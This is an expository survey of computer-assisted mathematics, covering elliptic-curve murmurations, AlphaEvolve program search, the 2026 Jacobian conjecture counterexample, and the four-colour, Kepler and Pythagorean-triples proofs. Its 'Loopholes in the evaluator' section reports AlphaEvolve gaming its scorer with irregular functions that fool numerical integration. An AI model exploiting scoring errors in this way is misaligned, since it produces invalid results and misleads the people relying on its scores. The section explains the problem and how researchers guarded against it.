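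Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, conjectured the first explicit formula for murmurations of elliptic curves. They sorted the curves by height, which for y² = x³ + ax + b is the larger of 4|a|³ and 27b², because mathematicians can prove many things about averages over curves sorted this way and almost nothing when they sort by conductor. The formula agrees well with data up to height 2²⁸ (about 268 million). They also proved a version that replaces the primes with whole numbers that have no small prime factors, but they think proving it for the primes themselves would be very difficult. Cowan (2024), in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures*, had derived another formula by assuming several unproved conjectures. Kumar (2026), in *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, narrowed the range that has to be averaged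 over, though only in a version that uses all whole numbers. As of November 2026, nobody had proved the pattern Pozdnyakov saw.

Some later searches led to a proof more quickly. *Unveiling Arithmetic Statistics of Congruent Number Elliptic Curves via Data Science* (2025) studies the curves y² = x³ − D²x. At a given prime p, aₚ for each curve is either zero or the value for y² = x³ − x, possibly with its sign changed. The average over the whole family therefore depends largely on how many curves have each sign, and the paper proves the limit of this average.

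Other patterns may come from the way a table was made. The first version of *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) claimed that the size of the Tate–Shafarevich group carries information about the aₚ that no other standard invariant in the conjecture captures. A correlation between the two would not be surprising in itself, because for curves of rank 0 the size given in the tables is calculated from the value of the L-function at s = 1, and the L-function is built from the aₚ. An astronomer would similarly have to check whether two columns in a catalogue were calculated from the same measurement.

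### Small curves and the average rank

The objects in a table are usually the smallest ones, and they may not be typical. The smallest conductor of an elliptic curve is 389 for rank 2, 5,077 for rank 3 and 234,446 for rank 4. A table of curves with conductor up to 5,000 would therefore contain none of rank 3.

This makes it hard to learn the average rank from data. Mathematicians widely believe that, in the long run, half of all elliptic curves have rank 0 and half have rank 1, with higher ranks making up 0% of the total, so the average is 1/2. Bektemirov, Mazur and colleagues (2006), in *Average Ranks of Elliptic Curves*, found that in every collection so far, including one with over 100 million curves, about two thirds of the curves had infinitely many rational points. Under the conjecture, this share should approach one half, but it hardly changed as the conductor grew.

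They suggested that both could be right. For the curves y² = x³ − d²x, a theoretical argument predicts that the number of exceptions (curves of even rank 2 or more) among the first D members grows like D^(3/4) × (log D)^(11/8). The exceptions eventually become a negligible share of the curves, but up to 100 million the graph of this formula looks almost straight, as it would if they were a fixed share. They feared that no amount of data would give even "lukewarm comfort" to believers in the conjecture until someone proved it.

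*Databases of elliptic curves ordered by height and distributions of Selmer groups and ranks* (Balakrishnan, Ho and colleagues, 2016) went further than earlier work by sorting the curves by height instead. It lists all 238,764,310 curves with height up to 2.7 × 10¹⁰.

| Rank | Share in the database | Conjectured share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 50% |
| 2 or more | 19.9% | 0% |

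The average rank in this database is 0.902. Manjul Bhargava and Arul Shankar had already proved that the long-run average is at most 0.885, so the average over this complete list of 239 million curves is certainly higher than the long-run average. But the running average stops rising at a height of about 6 × 10⁸ and then begins to fall, which no earlier database had shown. To study curves of greater height, Balakrishnan and colleagues drew 100,000 random curves from each of six ranges, starting at heights from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶, and found that the average continued to fall quickly.

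Unlike an astronomer, who can only sample galaxies within the range of telescopes, a mathematician can write down a curve of almost any height, but finding its rank is harder. About 81% of the ranks in the main database are known to be unconditional, while some of the rest depend on unproved statements, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture itself. For a few of the larger curves in the random samples, one step of the calculation took several days per curve.

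## Computer search for constructions and counterexamples

Some questions need only one good example, however untypical. The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for discs in the plane and 12 for balls in three-dimensional space. The kissing number in dimension 11 is unknown, but a list of 593 valid positions for the touching balls proves that it is at least 593.

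A short program can check the positions by measuring the distance between every pair. A program like this that automatically scores a proposed object is called an evaluator. The score does not depend on where the proposal came from, so a language model that is usually wrong can still be useful if a few of its many proposals score well.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2023) announced a system called FunSearch in December and claimed that it had made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems using large language models. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe the work in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In dimension n the points are the 3ⁿ lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or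 all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The lists made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set, since three digits can't all differ when there are only two to choose from. This gives 2⁸ = 256 points in dimension 8, and the question is how many more are possible.

Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, and the number of ways to choose a subset of them has nearly 2,000 digits. FunSearch therefore looks for a short program that builds a large cap set. People wrote a fixed part, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line, so the result is always a cap set. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. In each round, the system prompts the model with some of the best functions so far, and the model writes a new version. The evaluator runs this version and counts the points in its set. High-scoring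 functions go into the pool of examples for later rounds.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, suggest that searching among programs helps because many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck may not.

According to slides by Romera Paredes, FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in dimensions 1 to 7, and in dimension 8 it found one with 512 points, where the record had been 496. This set can also be used to build cap sets in higher dimensions. Pairing each of its points with every point of a second copy gives a cap set of 512² points in dimension 16, and adding more copies gives cap sets in still higher dimensions. With a more elaborate construction, FunSearch raised the rate at which cap sets are known to grow with the dimension n from about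 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs the same loop as FunSearch on a larger scale. FunSearch rewrote one function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines, allows the evaluator to run for hours, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

Its programs also differ in that they are usually search methods themselves. In this setup, which Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each program has perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object so far. It may use any technique, including a SAT solver, which looks for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search that goes through millions of candidates with little computation.

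AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces this to 49. Anyone can check such a scheme by expanding the algebra and comparing the result with the 16 entries of the product. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists complex matrix multiplication and the kissing number among AlphaEvolve's improvements.

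### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also reported its failures.

| Quantity | Best known value | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in dimension 11 (larger is better) | 592 | 593 | improved |
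| Difference-basis constant (smaller is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | improved |
| A constant in the arithmetic Kakeya problem (larger is better) | 1.61226 | 1.668 | improved |
| Energy of 282 electrons on a sphere (smaller is better) | 37147.294418 | 37147.294418 | matched |
| Smallest gap between 200 points on a sphere (larger is better) | 0.260990 | 0.260815 | missed |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal constant (larger is better) | 1.5675 | 1.533 | missed |

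Some of the improvements needed help from people. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the square of the set's size, divided by n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the old record, a set of 128 numbers for n = 6,166, until the team showed it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets. On another problem, it did much better once the team told it in the prompt that a construction of a certain size existed, without explaining how to build one. The team found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by an expert on the problem.

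Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and for one simple problem the cheapest way to beat the published record cost a few dollars in language-model calls. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports by contrast that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Both accounts can be right if a first version of an evaluator is quick to write but a good one takes longer.

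Records of this kind may not last long. One of the 67 problems is to find how closely a certain average of a non-negative function with itself can resemble a flat block, with 1 as a perfect score. The published record was 0.8892, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with a different method. When Georgiev and colleagues saw this, they ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961 using a function with 50,000 steps. AlphaEvolve's packings of 11 and 12 hexagons were surprisingly not quite symmetric, and Johann Schellhorn refined them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type and claims that it matches or surpasses AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. But on a related problem about averages, Damek Davis tried many optimisation methods and could not improve on AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.5032.

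### Loopholes in the evaluator

A search for high scores exploits mistakes in the scoring as readily as it finds good mathematics. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and if the dips raise the score, the search will tend to produce them.

This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which involved an integral that the evaluator could only estimate numerically. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it always ended up with a very irregular one whose integral was estimated wrongly, giving impossibly high scores. They later got good results on similar problems by allowing only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, for which such errors are easier to avoid. On another problem they compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary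 rounded arithmetic with a slower and more reliable one that used exact fractions.

These loopholes waste computing time, but they need not lead to false theorems if someone checks the final object exactly. For the kissing number, the evaluator accepted sphere positions with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, and a separate argument showed that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For some new arrangements of points on a sphere, the team had only high-precision candidates and left the proof to future work.

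### From examples to proofs

An example usually gives a bound in only one direction. A single arrangement of spheres shows that the kissing number in dimension 11 is at least 593, but showing that it is at most 868 required a proof that covers every possible arrangement. AlphaEvolve searched for counterexamples to conjectures of Smale, Crouzeix and Sidorenko, among others, and found none, but a failed search does not prove a conjecture.

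A computer search can sometimes also establish a general bound, if somebody has already proved a theorem that turns examples into bounds. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill space. A computer can then search for a function that gives a low limit, and that limit applies to every packing. AlphaEvolve produced competitive functions for this problem but no new record. The general reasoning came from Cohn and Elkies's theorem rather than from the search.

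An object can also suggest a proof if people, or another program, can see why it works. For this purpose, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for programs that work for every size of a problem and scored them on many sizes at once. One such problem concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with coordinates that are remainders modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve found a set of

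p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned one such proof into a formal proof in Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse easily, but Tao found a simpler and better one by working from it.

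A disappointing search can also be informative. Two of the constants in these problems belong to an inequality about polynomials whose zeros add up to 0, and the team thought they knew exactly which pairs were possible. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials to rule out all the other pairs, but some survived. Looking at the polynomials it had found, they realised they had not made full use of the condition on the zeros. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang later proved.

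### The Jacobian conjecture

A 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes only a few minutes to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of complex numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its derivatives, is non-zero at a point exactly when the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse, so different inputs always give different outputs. This is true for one variable, because the determinant is then the slope, and a polynomial with constant non-zero slope is a sloping straight line.

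Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the Jacobian conjecture in 1939, expanding on a version that Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces to Ludwig Kraus in 1884. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Computations had confirmed the two-variable case for polynomials of degree up to 100.

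In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a map with three variables on the social network X. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map has no inverse because it sends three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The coordinates of the output are then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

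It remains to show that the determinant is constant. A shortcut is to write u = 1 + xy and c = 1 − 3xy/2 − x²z/2. Wherever x is not 0, the outputs become

(u + u² − 2u³c)/x², 2(1 + 2u − 3u²c)/x and 2xc.

Their determinant with respect to x, u and c is 4/x³, and changing the variables from x, y, z to x, u, c multiplies it by −x³/2, giving −2. The resulting determinant is a polynomial and equals −2 wherever x is not 0, so it equals −2 everywhere.

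In the post, as quoted in NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026), Alpöge thanks "my close friend akhil for asking about it" and another close friend, "fable", for doing the work. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) identify the friends as Akhil Mathew and Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, where Alpöge works. Ramos and colleagues also checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and others had checked it in Lean by 20 July, the day of the post. The evidence that the model found the counterexample is Alpöge's word, but the counterexample can be verified without it. OpenAI had announced in May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture.

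The post does not explain how the model found the map, so the map may not have come from a scored search like AlphaEvolve's. Tao argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that brute force was unlikely to find it. The determinant of a general map of this degree has about 1,300 coefficients that would all have to be zero, while each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

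Tao then explains why the map works. Each input stands for two polynomials in new variables s and t, a linear one, xs + (1 + xy)t, and a quadratic one. The output lists the coefficients of their product, apart from one that is always 1. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can play the part of the linear polynomial, so three inputs lead to the same output. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for

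s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

and the three inputs above correspond to the three factors. The map still has an inverse near each input, because the chosen factor never shares a root with the quadratic and a small change cannot mix them up. Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why three unrestricted numbers can describe all the allowed pairs of polynomials.

Others soon built on the example. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with a geometric explanation on 23 July. Any three-variable counterexample gives one with more variables, since the map can leave the extra variables unchanged (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Gao also found a general construction that includes new types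 of counterexample in higher dimensions, in which a typical output can come from as many inputs as one likes. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gave a simpler way to find a counterexample. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) cites July counterexamples to two related conjectures. The two-variable case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

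## Proofs by exhaustive computation and proofs by new concepts

A single counterexample like Alpöge's can settle a question, but the proof of a theorem about all objects of some kind must cover every one of them. Sometimes mathematicians can show that the theorem follows from a finite list of cases, which a computer can then check. The result is a computer-assisted proof, in which some steps rely on a computation too long to check by hand. The first famous one, from 1976, showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour.

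### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found the proof at the University of Illinois. As they explain in *The Solution of the Four-Color-Map Problem* (Scientific American, 1977), their method extends a faulty proof that the barrister Alfred Kempe published in 1879. If some maps need five colours, one with the fewest countries is a minimal counterexample, and four colours are enough for every smaller map. Kempe tried to show that a minimal counterexample must contain one of a few small arrangements of countries but cannot contain any of them.

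Kempe proved that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. If a country has three neighbours, one can remove it, colour the smaller map, put the country back and give it the fourth colour. With four neighbours this may fail, because the neighbours may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around the country. In that case, he followed the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green, which frees red for the country. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

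Kempe needed two swaps for a country with five neighbours, and he missed that the first can disrupt the second. Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890. Appel and Haken repaired the proof by using 1,482 larger arrangements, called configurations, in place of the single country with five neighbours. (Some accounts give 1,834, the number in an earlier version.) The set is unavoidable, meaning that a minimal counterexample would have to contain at least one of the configurations. Each configuration is reducible, meaning that a minimal counterexample can't contain it. So there is no minimal counterexample, and four colours are always enough.

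To find unavoidable sets, Appel and Haken used a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. If three countries meet at every corner of the map, the charges always add up to 12. In a minimal counterexample every country has at least five neighbours, so only those with exactly five start with a positive charge. Now let each of these pass 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more neighbours. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge:

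- A country with five neighbours stays positive only if it borders a country with five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts at −1, so it needs payments from at least six of them, and two of those six must border each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and larger countries do no better.

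Every minimal counterexample would therefore contain two adjacent countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours next to one with six. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible. Appel and Haken needed far more elaborate rules, which they changed about 500 times as they found neighbourhoods that caused problems. They analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods while developing the final procedure, which they carried out by hand.

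The computer's task was to show that the configurations are reducible. A program lists every way to colour the ring of countries around a configuration and marks the colourings that extend to the countries inside. It then marks any other colouring that Kempe's swaps can turn into a marked one, however the chains run through the rest of the map. It repeats this step until it can mark no more. If it has marked every colouring, the configuration is reducible. A ring of 14 countries has about 20 million cases, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof*. Appel and Haken needed a stronger method for some configurations, and used 1,200 hours on three computers.

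Before Appel and Haken started, experts expected to need rings of up to 18 countries. Each extra country multiplied the computing time by about four, so an average ring of 18 would have taken over 100 hours, and a thousand of them more than 11 years. With better discharging rules, Appel and Haken needed no ring larger than 14, which cut the time for the largest cases by a factor of about 256. They had worked on the problem since 1972 and seldom waited more than a few days for the computer.

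The referees checked the discharging procedure from the authors' notes and ran an independent program for the reductions. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof for their own peace of mind, but soon gave up. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994), they write that the computer part disturbed them less than the part meant for checking by hand, which as far as they knew nobody had fully checked. They spent a year on a new proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules, where the earlier proof had more than 300. A person can check unavoidability in the new proof in a few months, and a computer can do it in a few minutes, but checking reducibility still requires a computer.

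### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof had brought experiments into mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Traditional proofs convince people, a person can survey them, and it is possible to formalise them.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and somebody could formalise it, but nobody can survey it, because checking the calculations would take more than a lifetime.
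3. People accept the calculations because they trust the computer, and this trust rests on empirical facts about machines and programs.

Tymoczko concluded that an experiment fills a gap in the proof. The theorem would then be the first that people know a posteriori, through experience, instead of a priori, by reason alone. He thought mathematicians would have to change their concept of proof to allow for this.

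Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument does not become a new kind of argument because another mathematician cannot follow it. Likewise, a program that uses ordinary methods of proof produces an ordinary proof, even if nobody can follow it. The possibility of error is a reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but this is also true of proofs by hand.

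Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that the proof had an empirical part but denied that this was new, since someone who does a long calculation on paper also relies on having made no mistakes. If they are right, much of Tymoczko's conclusion stands, because people already knew many older theorems partly through experience. His only error would be to say that the four-colour theorem was the first such theorem.

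The classification of finite simple groups supports their point about novelty. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. Each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved this in roughly 10,000 pages of journal articles, almost entirely by hand, though computers helped to construct some of the exceptions. They announced the proof as complete around 1980, but it had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than a thousand further pages. Hardly anyone can have checked the whole proof, so mathematicians who use the classification are trusting other people, as Appel and Haken trusted a computer.

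Tyler Burge's reply disputes the third premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* relates his work on computer-aided proof to his account of why people may rely on what others tell them. In 1998 he argued that reasoning always draws on resources such as memory. Someone halfway through a proof who remembers proving a lemma may rely on that memory without first testing it, unless there is a reason to doubt it. The conclusion follows from the remembered reasoning, and the reliability of memory is not one of its premises. On this view, Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way and know the theorem a priori, since the program did the reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster.

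Burge's comparison seems fair for a program whose authors specified every step. It is harder to apply to a neural network that outputs only a verdict that a theorem is true, because nobody can say what reasoning the network carried out. A network that produces a proof that a simple program can check is closer to the original case.

Whether people know a theorem a priori is a different question from how certain it is. Secco and Pereira report that Dag Prawitz sided with Tymoczko on the first question, but thought a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's. Appel recalled that the audience at a Berkeley talk on the proof split by age. Those over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

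Gonthier points out that running the same program again is weak evidence, since the most common cause of error is a programmer's mistake, which every run repeats. In 2005 he completed a formal version of the whole four-colour proof, including its programs, in the proof assistant Coq. A sceptic now mainly has to trust the statement of the theorem and Coq's kernel, the small program that checks each proof. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that getting a proof accepted by a proof assistant is usually harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician.

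### Two proofs about packing balls

Sphere packing is the problem of fitting equal balls into space as densely as possible. Mathematicians solved it in three dimensions with a huge calculation and in eight with a new idea. Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement in three dimensions is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), it consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The programs listed the possible patterns of balls around a central one, ruled them out by solving many small optimisation problems, and proved inequalities using arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds.

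After years of work, the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture said they were 99% certain that it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he and a large team finished in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that a computer can check the main argument in about five hours. This argument reduces the conjecture to three computational claims, which take far longer to check.

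In March 2016, Viazovska proved in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* that the densest packing in eight dimensions places the centres of the balls on the E₈ lattice, a grid that looks the same from each of its points. The balls fill about 25% of the space. The proof uses a theorem of Cohn and Elkies that derives an upper limit on the density of every packing from a suitable function. The reasoning is short when the centres form a lattice.

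Suppose balls of diameter √2 are centred on the points of a lattice in eight dimensions, and let V be the volume of space per ball. Suppose also that a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, both equal 1 at the origin, that f is never positive at a distance of √2 or more from the origin, and that f̂ is never negative. By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of f over the lattice points equals 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a related lattice. The sum of f is at most 1, because every lattice point other than the origin is at least √2 away from it, where f is never positive. The sum of f̂ is at least 1, because f̂ is 1 at the origin and never negative elsewhere. So 1 ≥ 1/V, which means that each ball takes up at least one unit of volume. In the E₈ lattice each ball takes up exactly one unit, so no lattice in eight dimensions is denser.

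The difficulty was finding such a function. For the two sums to balance exactly, f and f̂ must both be 0 at every distance between points of E₈ (√2, √4, √6 and so on). Cohn and Elkies had conjectured in 2003 that such a function existed. Henry Cohn recalls in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing* (2016) that it remained mysterious despite considerable effort.

Viazovska built the function from two parts, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses. According to *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016), beyond the distance √2 each part is a squared sine multiplied by an integral of a modular form or a closely related function. The squared sine makes the function zero at the right distances, and the symmetries of the modular forms give the right behaviour under the Fourier transform.

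Viazovska and four colleagues soon found a similar function for 24 dimensions. The same techniques led to theorems on how to reconstruct certain functions from their values, and those of their Fourier transforms, at separate points. *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) still describes a proof in four dimensions as "far out of reach". A conceptual proof can be much shorter than an exhaustive one, but in this case it depended on a special function that may have no counterpart in most dimensions.

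### A 200-terabyte proof

Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, which is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is impossible. Such a division exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

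They rewrote the problem for a SAT solver. Each number that appears in a triple gets a yes-or-no variable for whether it is in the first part. Each triple gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is in the first part and that at least one is not. For the numbers up to 7,825, this makes 18,944 conditions on 6,494 variables.

A triple can be dropped if one of its numbers appears in no other triple, because that number can be placed last, so that the three are not all in the same part. Repeating this step left 14,672 conditions on 3,745 variables. The two parts are also interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues put 2,520, the number in the most triples, in the first part.

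A solver makes guesses and works out what follows from them. If 3 and 4 are in the first part, 5 must be in the second. If 12 is in the second part too, 13 must be in the first, because 5, 12 and 13 are also a triple. When guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver adds a condition that rules out the combination responsible and tries again.

The problem was too hard to solve in one piece, so one program split it into a million cases by fixing where some well-chosen numbers go, then split these into billions of smaller ones. A second program, better at finding short contradictions, dealt with the small cases. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

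A computer can check in a second whether a given division of the numbers up to 7,824 works. For 7,825 there are about 10²³⁵⁵ possible divisions, and mathematicians want more than a solver's report that none of them works. The program therefore recorded every condition it added, so that a separate checker can confirm that no step turns a solvable problem into an unsolvable one and that the last step is a contradiction. The full record took up almost 200 terabytes, but anyone can reconstruct and check it from a 68-gigabyte certificate that Heule and colleagues published.

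### Where the insight lies

Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, writes that everyone accepts the four-colour theorem but that no proof lets a reader see why four colours are enough. Edward Swart argued in 1980 that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, neither does any other proof by exhaustion. Such a proof shows that the theorem follows if certain cases all have a certain property, lists those cases, and confirms that each has it. Swart saw no difference in principle between a list short enough to check in one's head and one that needs a computer.

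By this comparison, much of the insight is in the first step. In Appel and Haken's proof, that step brings infinitely many maps down to 1,482 configurations. Discharging also explains why at least one of them must appear, since the total charge is positive and has to collect somewhere. But the proof relies on calculation alone to show that these particular configurations are reducible, and doesn't explain why they are.

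The first step is almost trivial in the Pythagorean proof. Any way of dividing all the whole numbers would also divide the first 7,825, so if those can't be divided, the whole question is settled. Heule and colleagues call proofs by SAT solvers "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They had good ideas about how to split up the search, but these don't explain why 7,825 is the limit. It is also unclear whether the limit has any explanation beyond the accumulation of triples. The proof does not show whether dividing the numbers into three parts must fail as well, which Heule and colleagues left as a conjecture.

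A proof can use more computation and also give more understanding. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) used more than 8,200 configurations and had programs sort over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into few enough groups to check. This took a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Earlier proofs found one place where a map could be made smaller, while the new one finds a number of places proportional to the size of the map, even in large regions where the charge after discharging is zero everywhere. A program can shrink the map in all these places together, so it can four-colour a map of n countries in time roughly proportional to n log n, compared with n² for the method of Robertson and colleagues.

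## Proving theorems in analysis with controlled rounding error

The programs behind the four-colour and Pythagorean proofs dealt with colours and yes-or-no choices, which a computer can store exactly. Analysis, which includes calculus and differential equations, deals mostly with real numbers and functions. A computer has to round most real numbers, so its answers in analysis are nearly always slightly wrong. Mathematicians can still use such an answer in a proof if they know how large the error can be. Rigorous numerics is numerical calculation with a proven bound on every error. Lanford (1984), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Analysis*, described it as less familiar than using computers to explore problems or test whole numbers.

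### Interval arithmetic

In interval arithmetic, a program replaces each real number with an interval that certainly contains it. To add two intervals, it adds their lower ends and upper ends separately, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and largest of the products ac, ad, bc and bd as the new ends. The results may have too many digits to store, so the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, which is known as outward rounding.

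Suppose a program keeps three digits and starts from the facts that π is in [3.14, 3.15] and √2 is in [1.41, 1.42]. Their product is between 4.4274 and 4.473, so the program stores the interval [4.42, 4.48]. Although every number in the calculation is approximate, the result proves that π√2 is less than 4.5. As *A contractible Schiffer counterexample on the half-sphere* (2025) points out, the program doesn't need to find the exact interval, as long as the interval it stores contains the exact one.

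The main difficulty is that the intervals can grow too wide to be useful. If x is between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25. But interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1], because it treats the two factors as independent and so allows both to be 1. Cutting the range of x into ten equal pieces and treating each separately lowers the upper bound to 0.3, and using a hundred pieces lowers it to 0.255.

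A similar problem arises when a program follows a moving object. Suppose the object starts somewhere in a square, and the motion turns this square through 45 degrees. The program encloses the turned square in the smallest upright one that contains it, which has sides about 1.41 times as long. After ten such steps the program's square is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set of positions has not grown. This is called the wrapping effect. Programs can limit it by cutting large boxes into smaller ones and following each separately.

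### From an approximate solution to a true one

In the Newton–Kantorovich method, mathematicians start from an approximate solution, which ordinary numerical software can compute, and prove that a true solution lies within some distance r of it. Searching a large space for an exact solution by trying every small interval would be hopeless.

Take the equation x² = 2 and the approximate solution 1.4142. Its residual, the amount by which it fails to solve the equation, is 1.4142² − 2 = −0.00003836. Newton's method corrects an approximation by subtracting the residual divided by the derivative, which here is 2 × 1.4142 = 2.8284. If the derivative is kept fixed at this value, one step takes x to

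T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.8284.

The step leaves x unchanged if and only if x² = 2. It moves 1.4142 by about 1.36 × 10⁻⁵, which is the corrected residual.

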